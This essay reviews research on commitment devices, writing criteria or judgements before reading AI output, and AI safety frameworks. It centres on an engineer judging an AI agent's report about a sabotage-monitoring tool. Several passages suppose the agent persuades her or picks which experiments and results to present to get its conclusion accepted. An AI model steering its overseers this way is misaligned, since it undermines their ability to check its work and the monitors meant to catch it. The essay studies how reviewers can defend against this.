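*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the standard evidence on commitment at work for two decades. In its main laboratory study, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three long texts. Supposedly, people with evenly spaced deadlines found 136 errors on average, people with a single final deadline found 71, and people who set their own deadlines fell in between.

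Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the study with 124 participants. When people could set their own binding deadlines, about nine in ten did. But neither the deadlines people set themselves nor those imposed on them clearly affected how many errors they found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never handed in their work.

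Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who also ran the Beatles study, later concluded in *Artificial Deadlines* (2026) that someone had tampered with the original data or made them up. Among other anomalies, 18 of the 20 people with a single final deadline had found exactly as many errors in each of the three texts as another participant. The journal retracted the original paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely accepted that the data could not be trusted and said he was not sure how this had happened. His co-author, who had never had access to the data, had asked for the retraction.

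That co-author, Wertenbroch, argues that there is still good evidence that people are willing to restrict themselves, and the replication supports this. It does not show that the restrictions help. Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment by Burger and colleagues in which people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets.

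### How often people break their own contracts

In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 savers in the Philippines and offered half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits and fined them if they stopped. They could choose the instalments and the fine themselves, and 27% of those offered the account signed up.

The account raised average bank savings by 429 pesos per person offered it, about three times the effect of a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested. But 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid fines of 150 to 300 pesos, around a day's wage. A company that looked only at the average would miss this. Most people either completed the plan or stopped right after the first deposit, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone. John thinks many, like the gym member, chose fines too small to change their behaviour.

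John also compared her results with those of earlier studies. Low rates of follow-through are common:

| Commitment | Share who signed up | Share of signers who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock savings until they reach a target | 28% (including date-based locks) | 10% |
| Forfeit a deposit if still smoking | 11% | 34% |
| Save in instalments, with a self-chosen fine | 27% | 45% |
| Forfeit money after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
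| Bet on losing weight | Not measured | 20% |

A broken commitment can still be useful. Several smokers who failed the test said they had at least cut down. John also notes an exception to the pattern in a study of workers by Kaur and colleagues, where the stakes were large and the workers set themselves cautious targets.

No meta-analysis seems to settle how well commitment devices work in general. Davydenko, Kolbuszewska and Peetz (2021) pooled 29 studies of 12 financial self-control strategies and found that they reduced spending and increased saving, but the strategies were of many kinds, so the result is not specific to commitment devices. In health, *The effect of commitment-making on weight loss and behaviour change in adults*, a systematic review, found three studies that compared commitments with minimal contact and reported on exercise. Two found no short-term increase in physical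 activity from signed contracts. The third found a benefit, based partly on self-reports.

### Does signing up show self-knowledge?

If people chose commitments because they understood their own weaknesses, a company could offer reviewers a rubric and let those who needed it take it. Carrera and colleagues tested this assumption by offering gym members either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in four weeks. When the threshold was 12 visits, 49% chose the conditional payment, although they could have taken the guaranteed $80 and gone to the gym anyway.

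The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they went to the gym *less* often than the threshold. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the threshold, even though few people need help to go less. Carrera and colleagues report in a later summary that about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. They suggest that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth. Telling members how much people tend to overestimate their own attendance made them less likely to take a contract to go more.

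The contracts changed behaviour. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went about 3.5 more times. But the researchers estimate that, after accounting for missed payments and badly timed visits, people who chose these contracts lost an average of $8 to $19, depending on the threshold.

The other experiments differed in who signed. In the locked-savings study, women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, but the researchers found no clear effect among men. In John's study, people who were more aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign, but more likely to keep the commitment if they did. Smokers who signed and those who declined both smoked around 14 cigarettes a day, but before hearing of the contract, 74% of those who signed had expected to quit within six months, compared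 with 48% of those who declined.

A voluntary rubric may miss the reviewers who need it most. An engineer who believes she can't be persuaded sees no reason to fix her criteria in advance, and in the original police-chief experiments the evaluators most confident of their objectivity were also the most biased. A compulsory rubric would cover her, but might do little good if she didn't want one.

### A private rubric is a soft commitment

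If the engineer keeps her rubric in a file on her own computer, she can change the pass mark in a few seconds and feel only some discomfort. She may not feel even that if the report has given her what feels like a good reason. The savers and smokers faced stronger barriers, and many still failed.

The engineer also chooses the item scores herself, whereas the bank tested the smokers' urine and the smokers could not change the result. She can keep the pass mark at 22 and reinterpret the evidence to justify the three missing points. A penalty for overriding the rule might even encourage this, because inflating a score would get her the verdict she wanted without incurring the penalty.

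Soft commitments can still last when breaking them takes some effort. Ashraf and colleagues describe a pension plan by Thaler and Benartzi in which American employees agreed to save part of their future pay rises. They could leave by submitting a single form, but they typically stayed, and their savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. The employees had volunteered, so the plan may not explain the whole increase. A company could use the same inertia by setting up its review form so that the total and the verdict are calculated automatically. The engineer would have to file a separate request with a reason to override the verdict.

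A stricter version would keep the tool switched off after a failing score until a second reviewer approved an override. This would be difficult to evade quietly, but it would also make a badly chosen rubric more harmful. Many savers broke plans they had designed themselves, so the engineer should probably set fewer requirements than she would like, and only ones she is prepared to enforce when doing so is inconvenient.

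### Where the comparison with Odysseus breaks down

Odysseus knew before he set out that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer for the rocks, and that this would be a mistake, because nothing in the song could be a good reason to do it. A smoker who quits in January is in much the same position, since a craving in March is no evidence about whether quitting was a good idea.

The engineer can't know in advance whether a wish to change her criteria will be a mistake. She may learn from the report that one of her requirements makes no sense for this kind of tool. Her later self has read forty pages that her earlier self hadn't, and may know better. Economic models of commitment include uncertainty and the disadvantage of losing flexibility, but the problem in them is usually the later self's impatience. The engineer's later self might instead be misled, better informed, or both.

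She will also find it harder to learn from failure. A smoker who relapses knows it, and gym members can look up how often they went. But an engineer who has been persuaded to accept a flawed report still thinks she was right, perhaps until the tool misses something, so she may never discover that she needed a commitment.

The locked savings account suggests one way to allow for good reasons to break a commitment. Clients could withdraw money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. The bank had decided in advance which reasons would count, and the proof came from someone other than the client. The engineer could similarly let herself drop a criterion only if a colleague, or a source that the agent did not write, confirms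 the report's objection to it. A well-written paragraph alone would then not be enough to change her criteria, though the rule would also block some correct arguments, and a persuasive agent might still point her to a misleading source.

### Safety thresholds at AI companies

AI developers have made similar commitments on a much larger scale. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place if a model has them. The company writes these thresholds before it tests the model, when it doesn't yet know which answer it will want. As in the engineer's example, the thresholds are criteria and the required safeguards are part of the decision rule.

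Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have both since changed their commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its other policies. The new version also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

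In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not keep its safeguards in step with its models. It revised the policy in October 2024, saying that a year's experience had shown the need for a more flexible approach. In May 2025, the month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what competitors did. It argued that tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not meet some of the stricter requirements unless the rest of the industry also acted.

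The companies have a reasonable case for revising their commitments. They wrote the first versions when hardly anyone had experience of testing for these capabilities, so some of the early thresholds were bound to be poor. A developer that stops alone may also achieve little if less careful ones carry on. Both companies published their revisions, so outsiders can compare the versions, which readers of many scientific studies cannot do.

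Critics can reply that competition was the pressure these promises had to withstand. Everyone could foresee in 2023 that rivals would keep building and that pausing would be expensive. A promise offers little protection if it gives way when it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI's exception for rivals does resemble the bank's exceptions, because the company set out conditions before using it. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its conditions hold, whereas the bank asked for a hospital bill as proof.

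The timing of a change helps show whether a company is learning or making an excuse. A company that rewrites a threshold long before any model is close to reaching it is probably learning, and has little to gain from a particular answer. A change made just as a model is about to fall under the rule deserves more suspicion, even if the stated reason is sound, because the company then knows which models the new wording will let through. Anthropic's security change of May 2025 came at such a moment. That doesn't prove the stated reason was an excuse. A company in that position could ask an outside body to approve the change before it takes effect.

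## Does recording your own judgement before seeing the AI's answer help?

Recording a judgement first helps people reject an AI's wrong answers, but it can also make them reject right ones. Fixed criteria leave the engineer's verdict open, but if she writes "the tool probably catches about half of all sabotage attempts" before reading the report, she commits to an answer.

Researchers have tested having people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer far more often than they have tested fixed criteria, probably because it is easy to set up. For example, a radiologist can read an X-ray before seeing the computer's reading. In many of these tests the AI is sometimes right, so researchers can also see what people lose by sticking to their own answers.

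### Paper and an erasable pad

The idea is older than AI. In the 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard asked students which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but in 24 of the 36 rounds, three other people all appeared to pick the same wrong line before the student answered. In some sessions, the three were actors in the same room. In others, the student sat behind a partition and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel.

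Some students wrote down their own choice before they learned what the others had chosen. One group used a toy writing pad and wiped it clean after each round, so nobody else could ever read it. Another used an unsigned sheet of paper and threw it away afterwards. A third signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter. On average, students gave the others' wrong answer this many times out of 24:

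| What students wrote on beforehand | Behind a partition | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Erasable pad | 3.90 | Not tested |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Signed sheet | 1.38 | 2.52 |

The groups had only 11 to 13 students each, so the benefit of the erasable pad is uncertain, though the benefit of paper is much clearer. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that the unsigned sheet worked so well because students felt that others could see what they had written. If so, the engineer will be more likely to stick to her answer if she records it in a file her colleagues can open than in a private one.

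The other people were wrong in every round that counted, so students were always right to stick to their own answers. The experiment therefore could not have detected any harm from doing so.

The study also dealt mainly with a kind of pressure that an AI report may not exert. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished the wish to meet other people's expectations from the willingness to treat their answers as evidence, and they expected written commitments to work against the first. In their example, a trusted measuring instrument that contradicts a person's own eyes might well change the person's mind, but hardly through social pressure. The engineer has little reason to please the agent that wrote her report, though she may want to please her team. Students behind the partitions who were told that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets copied the wrong answer 12.47 times out of 24 on average,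 about twice as often as students without a group prize. The experimenters did not test whether writing first would have helped those students.

### Answering before the machine does

In one of the earlier tests with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested answers and explained them. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these obstacles cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer.

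| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

The obstacles more than tripled people's accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people with no AI did much better than that. Overall, the obstacles made no clear difference to accuracy. Because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that the obstacles lowered people's accuracy by about five percentage points when it was right (roughly 67% against 72%).

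The three obstacles did not clearly differ in their effects. Answering first may therefore have helped because, like a 30-second wait, it gave people time to think, and the commitment itself may have added little. When people also had to choose the best replacement, which was harder, the obstacles clearly helped only those who enjoy demanding mental work. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the obstacles, but quotes the view that professionals in high-stakes work may accept them more readily than ordinary users.

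Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, varied only whether people judged before or after seeing an AI's assessment. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty, based on seven witness statements about each. Half saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement, while the other half judged first. The AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Across this experiment and a second, preregistered one, wrong assessments lowered people's accuracy, especially when people saw them before judging.

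However, the AI's mistake should have been easy to notice, because all seven statements about the third defendant pointed to the opposite conclusion, five of them clearly. The engineer is unlikely to have this much evidence against a flawed report.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that experts behave somewhat differently. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's readings along with the X-ray, while others recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing that the AI's readings differed.

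Radiologists who saw the AI's readings first were only slightly more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also followed its mistakes. The order mattered very little for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because experts check more carefully when a mistake could be fatal. Answering first took no extra time overall.

When radiologists disagreed with the AI, those who had answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. This is worrying because a disagreement between two competent readers is a good reason to ask a third. If the engineer's own answer differs from the report's, she may need a rule that sends the question to someone else, since writing her answer down could make her less likely to ask for another opinion.

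### Newer experiments with mixed results

Cognitive forcing has since failed in some harder settings. In a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 people used AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. This null result doesn't prove that forcing never works for such decisions, but the sample was larger than those in the experiments by Buçinca, Agudo and Fogliato.

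In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a chatbot helped 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation, and at set points it flattered them, promoted a brand or used another manipulative tactic. People followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations without any protection, and 53.7% with a warning at the moment of manipulation. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other results. The groups had about 30 people each, so the written response may have had an effect too small to detect. This is only indirect evidence about answering first, because people were responding to a warning and had not committed to an answer before the conversation.

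Other forms of forcing have done better, and one was tested on work more like the engineer's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. Before reading the draft, people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not make the work feel harder. Doing both brought no further benefit. People nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is a reason to measure whether such a step works instead of asking reviewers whether they liked it.

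In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues gave people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues note in their summary that the complete solution reduced it further, so making people do more of the work is not always the best protection.

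Military training may matter as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point a target to identify, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were better than similar members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm. Both groups answered before seeing the advice, so the study can't show whether answering first helped, but it does suggest that people who answer first can differ a good deal in how well they use advice. The cadets had volunteered and differed from the public in more than their training, so the reason for their advantage is uncertain.

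### Good advice that people turn down

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of how people treat advice that contradicts them. It covers ten datasets, with 41,809 choices by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People rejected the AI's advice 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong, but adopted its answer only 34% of the time when they were wrong and it was right.

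These rates do not show that recording an answer made people stubborn. Six of the datasets include each person's choices with and without the AI, though in two of these the choices were at least two weeks apart. For the other four, the researchers inferred the rates by comparing people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not. The comparison by Fogliato and colleagues is better evidence of the effect of answering first, and it also suggests that doing so makes people more stubborn.

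Whether such stubbornness helps depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees. In the ten datasets, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At the rates above, people would end up right in about 18 of those 34 cases, compared with 21 if they always followed the AI and 13 if they always ignored it.

More generally, if the AI is right in a share *r* of the disagreements, people with these habits end up right in

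0.34*r* + 0.80(1 − *r*)

of them, while people who always follow the AI end up right in *r*. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.55. Below that, it is better to be stubborn, and above it, following the AI every time gives more right answers. The calculation assumes that people's habits stay the same as the AI improves, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly accepting a report is worse, as it may be for the monitoring tool, it makes sense to put up with more lost good advice.

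### Asking a second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues suggest not showing people the AI's answer at all. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority wins.

The researchers tested this by combining choices that people had already made without AI. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The gain came entirely from the cases where the AI was right:

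| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy compared with ordinary AI advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| How often the tiebreaker chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |

When the AI was wrong, the second person often made the same mistake, presumably because some cases are hard for both people and AI. People who had seen the wrong advice and disagreed with it did much better, keeping their own right answer 80% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

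It also needs people who know the subject. Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tiebreaker are right. With an AI that is right 87% of the time and people who are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time. If people are right only 51% of the time, the majority is right about 70% of the time, and the company would do better to trust the AI alone. The 51% and 87% figures come from one of the ten datasets, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Berger and colleagues' method did worse than AI advice with an explanation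 in only three of sixteen comparisons, all from that dataset.

The engineer may be more like the hotel reviewers than the skin specialists. A second opinion from a colleague who knows as little as she does would add at most a little protection. It would also take up the colleague's time fairly often, because 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a tiebreaker.

### When the AI argues its case

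In most of the ten datasets, the AI gave only an answer, sometimes with a confidence score. The engineer's agent gives her forty pages of argument, and there is reason to think people abandon their first answers more easily when the AI gives arguments.

The judges in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues also answered before they talked to a single AI adviser. When the adviser argued against a right answer, they kept it 49% of the time, compared with 80% in the study by Berger and colleagues. When the adviser was right, they gave up a wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 34%. The tasks and people were different, so the adviser's arguments may explain only part of the gap. But if the arguments explain much of it, writing down an answer first will block less advice, both good and bad, when the advice comes in a report than when it is a bare suggestion. Recchia and colleagues likewise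 had their freelancers record an estimate before reading GPT-4's explanation, and the freelancers still became more confident in its wrong answers.

The engineer's first answer will also be less useful than a radiologist's. A radiologist can study the same X-ray as the AI and form an opinion before seeing its reading. But most of the engineer's evidence is in the report, so anything she writes before opening it is closer to a guess. If she keeps to that guess after reading the report, she is ignoring a week of experiments, and if she drops it straight away, writing it down has helped her very little.

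### When the first answer is the one she wants

Her guess may also reflect what her team hopes for. If she writes "the tool works" and then opens a flawed report that reaches the same conclusion, she will find nothing in it that contradicts her, and she may take the agreement as independent confirmation even though her guess was only a wish.

People seem to be less careful with advice they already agree with. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. Some extra trust is reasonable if the psychologist's judgement is sound, since two judgements that agree are more likely to be right than one, but it is less reasonable if the psychologist and the AI have made the same mistake.

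An engineer who records her own answer first has something to compare with a report that contradicts it, so a prior answer can help against persuasion. It offers little help against motivated acceptance, where she accepts a report because she wants it to be true, and could make it worse by committing her to what had only been a hope. Criteria set in advance can help even when she agrees with the report, because she still has to check whether it contains the evidence she asked for.

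### What forensic examiners write down first

Some fingerprint examiners avoid part of this problem by recording observations before they reach a verdict. They mark the features of the crime-scene print, such as where ridges end or split, before looking at the suspect's print. If they saw the suspect's print first, they might find matching features in a smudge.

After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners had begun to see features in the bag's print because they had seen them in Mayfield's. The FBI later required examiners to document the crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's. This case shows how the error can happen, but a single case can't show how many errors the rule prevents.

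Linear sequential unmasking extends this to other forensic evidence. Examiners see information in a fixed order, starting with the evidence from the crime scene, and record what they find at each step. They may revise earlier notes within limits, but the originals remain on file, so anyone can see what changed after the examiners saw the suspect's sample. This record resembles the amendment log the engineer could keep for her rubric.

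She could use the same order. A colleague could first give her the report's methods and raw results, without the summary or the discussion, and she could score the evidence against her rubric and write down the scores before reading the agent's case for switching the tool on. Her scores would then rest on more than a guess. But a crime-scene print exists before anyone chooses a suspect, while an agent trying to get its conclusion accepted may have chosen which experiments to run and which results to put in the tables.

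## What is lost by writing criteria before reading any output?

People often find out what they want by looking at examples, so a reviewer who writes her criteria before reading any output may choose the wrong ones. The engineer might require a fair comparison with the existing tool and never think to ask whether the new one slows down the agents it watches. If the report shows that it does, she can't count this against the tool because her rubric is fixed.

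### A rule about proper nouns

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers use EvalGen, their tool for helping people grade AI outputs automatically. The outputs were named entities, such as people and companies, that a model had picked out from 100 tweets. The developers chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw how well automatic checks agreed with their marks. Seven chose criteria first, mostly from a list that GPT-4 suggested, and two graded some outputs first.

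The developers' criteria kept changing as they graded, which the researchers named **criteria drift**. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria.

Two evaluators started with the rule that every entity must be a proper noun, and they marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* entities be proper nouns.

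Developers who loosen a criterion after reading outputs may have learned that it was too strict. Before seeing any tweets, it is easy to write that "all" the items in a list must be names, but a list with nine correct names and one common noun may still be useful. The developers may also have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. Shankar and colleagues write that developers reinterpreted criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which sounds more like lowering the standard.

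The answer depends on what the list is for. One wrong entry does little harm if a person is going to read the list, but it could be embarrassing if a program will automatically email every company on it. The exercise did not specify a use, so nobody can say whether "most" was the better rule. The developers couldn't necessarily have settled it by examining their motives either, since people who bend a standard usually feel objective while doing it.

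Other changes more clearly reflected learning. Two developers had the same rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while the other wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The first developer could spell out what the rule meant only after grading several outputs, and doing so made the criterion clearer but no easier to meet.

The study also shows that keeping to old criteria can distort later marks. One of the two developers with the proper-noun rule said twice that he or she had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. An engineer who can't amend her rubric could reject a sound report for the same reason.

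Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria cannot be fully determined before people have judged outputs. Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that first drafts of criteria leave things out. They observed nine developers for about an hour each, nearly all working on a task someone else had set. The researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adapting them to whatever outputs they saw.

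These outputs were only lists of names and contained no arguments. Criteria can evidently drift without persuasion, so when the engineer wants to change her rubric after reading a report, the report's arguments may not be the reason.

### What people add after reading

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison of criteria written before and after reading outputs. The study used five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay people who had got help from a dietitian or tutor, and five AI models. Each participant and model wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight. They first saw only the request, then read three AI-written answers and revised or added to their criteria.

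The experts used a lot of their specialist knowledge before seeing any answers. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. Reading the answers then prompted the experts to add criteria they had missed. When one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both.

But all three groups also began to ask for features that the answers happened to have. After reading answers with clear headings and lists, one dietitian added a criterion asking for "a bulleted list of foods beneath recommendations". The experts had written no criteria about visual formatting before reading the answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the maths teachers 1.8. The dietitians' average number of criteria about whether an answer was understandable rose from zero to 4.2.

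Some of these may be good criteria, since a patient who can't follow the advice won't benefit from it. But a criterion copied from an answer favours that answer. The engineer's report scored 19 out of 32 on her original rubric, below the pass mark of 22 (about 69%). Suppose she likes the report's list of recommendations so much that she adds a criterion for having one, with a weight of 3. Full marks on it bring the report's total to 31 out of 44, or 70%. If she keeps the pass mark at the same percentage, the report now passes, although its evidence is no better.

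A criterion that the engineer adds because the report got something wrong lowers the report's score. The models in the study rarely added such criteria. Their later criteria mostly described what the answers already contained, which is a reason not to let a model revise the engineer's rubric after it has read the report.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they were seeing genuine criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They can't tell, partly because everyone read the answers before writing the second set of criteria. A comparison group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking, without reading anything, might have added some of the same criteria. The researchers also did not test whether either set led to better verdicts. They recommend having experts write criteria before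 seeing any outputs and, if there is money for it, bringing them back later to look for errors and omissions.

More experience with outputs doesn't always improve people's standards. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people assessed chatbot answers over several rounds and became more familiar with the criteria, but not necessarily more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge an answer by how many it had rather than whether they were genuine or relevant. An engineer who changed her rubric this way would be easier to fool, even though she would feel that she had learned something.

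### Standards that move by themselves

Locking reviewers' priorities could do real damage if those priorities change a lot from month to month. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested how stable such priorities are. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, six ideas came from an AI system and one came from people. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

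The repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher the second time, but this could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual scores moved much more. The agreement between a researcher's two scores was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. Most of the movement looks like noise, so the word "drifts" in the title is a little strong.

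The weights were steadier. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from how well each of the eight qualities predicted the overall score, and found no clear change between the rounds. This suggests that these researchers would have lost little by locking their weights for a few weeks, because they would have wanted about the same ones. However, the estimates describe the whole group, so individual changes could have cancelled out. Nobody gave the researchers a reason to change their weights either, whereas a report might.

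Over longer periods, standards can also rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared answers from two models and could say that both were bad. For 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly. The rise averaged 1.4 percentage points a month across the models. Since the models had not got worse, the voters must have become harder to please.

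A rubric that nobody updates could therefore become too lenient. The engineer might set a pass mark in January that lets through work her whole team would consider poor by December. This is a reason to write a new rubric for each decision, or at least to review an old one regularly, but it doesn't justify changing a rubric halfway through a report.

Both studies also suggest detecting such movement by tracking scores for something that has not changed. In the voting study, subtracting the change in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.19. The engineer could similarly re-mark an old report from time to time. If it scores much higher or lower than before, her standards have probably moved, although a single report is a noisy guide.

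### Rubrics that scientists wrote in advance

The best available figures on how much criteria miss when experts write them carefully come from *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set out what a successful one would have to achieve. A model turned their answers into task instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to these before seeing any AI-written paper. For instance, they could tell without reading an output that improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions was a vague requirement, and they changed it to at least four of the five.

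Nine agents then wrote a paper on each topic. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. To check the rubrics, the researchers gave the scientists three of the AI-written papers on their topic, without saying which agent wrote each. They asked whether each paper had met its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would point out, and how its scientific quality compared with the original paper's. They split the answers into separate comments and checked whether the rubric had an item on each. Where it did, they checked whether an AI judge using the rubric agreed with the scientist.

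| Subject of the comments | Number | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, if covered | Covered, with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

These figures pool the comments on all the papers, and the last column follows from the two before it. With so few scientists, the figures are uncertain. The 75%, for example, has a confidence interval from 52% to 100%.

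The scientists anticipated nearly everything they would later say about whether a paper had done its job, and most of what they would criticise as reviewers, which seems to weaken the objection considerably. They anticipated much less of what they would say about overall scientific quality. One complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a rubric item. Another thought that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric included this criterion, but the AI judge accepted a long list of comparisons with earlier methods as meeting it, so the fault was in the scoring.

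There are several reasons to think the figures flatter the rubrics:

- **The same scientists set the standards and judged the papers.** Having said what a good follow-up needed, they may have read the papers with those points in mind and overlooked others. If so, the rubric partly shaped the comments that it seems to have predicted.
- **A model drafted the rubrics.** A long, thorough draft has an item on nearly every subject, and a comment counted as covered if a single item addressed it. Experts who start with a blank page might cover less.
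- **No comparison group judged the papers without writing criteria first.** Such a group might have raised problems that never occurred to the scientists who had already committed themselves.
- **The papers were all failures.** The scientists were mostly listing faults, so a judge that found fault with everything would have agreed with them most of the time. The check can't show whether the rubrics would have recognised a good paper.

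The first of these is a bigger problem for the measurement than for the defence. The engineer hopes that writing criteria will make people stick to them when they read. But if it does, the 94% doesn't measure how many important things she would have noticed without them.

The scientists were also experts writing about follow-ups to their own work. The developers in EvalGen were seeing their task for the first time and had to change their criteria within an hour. Criteria written in advance probably miss more when the writer knows less about the task, which is a problem for the engineer.

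### When is it worth locking the criteria?

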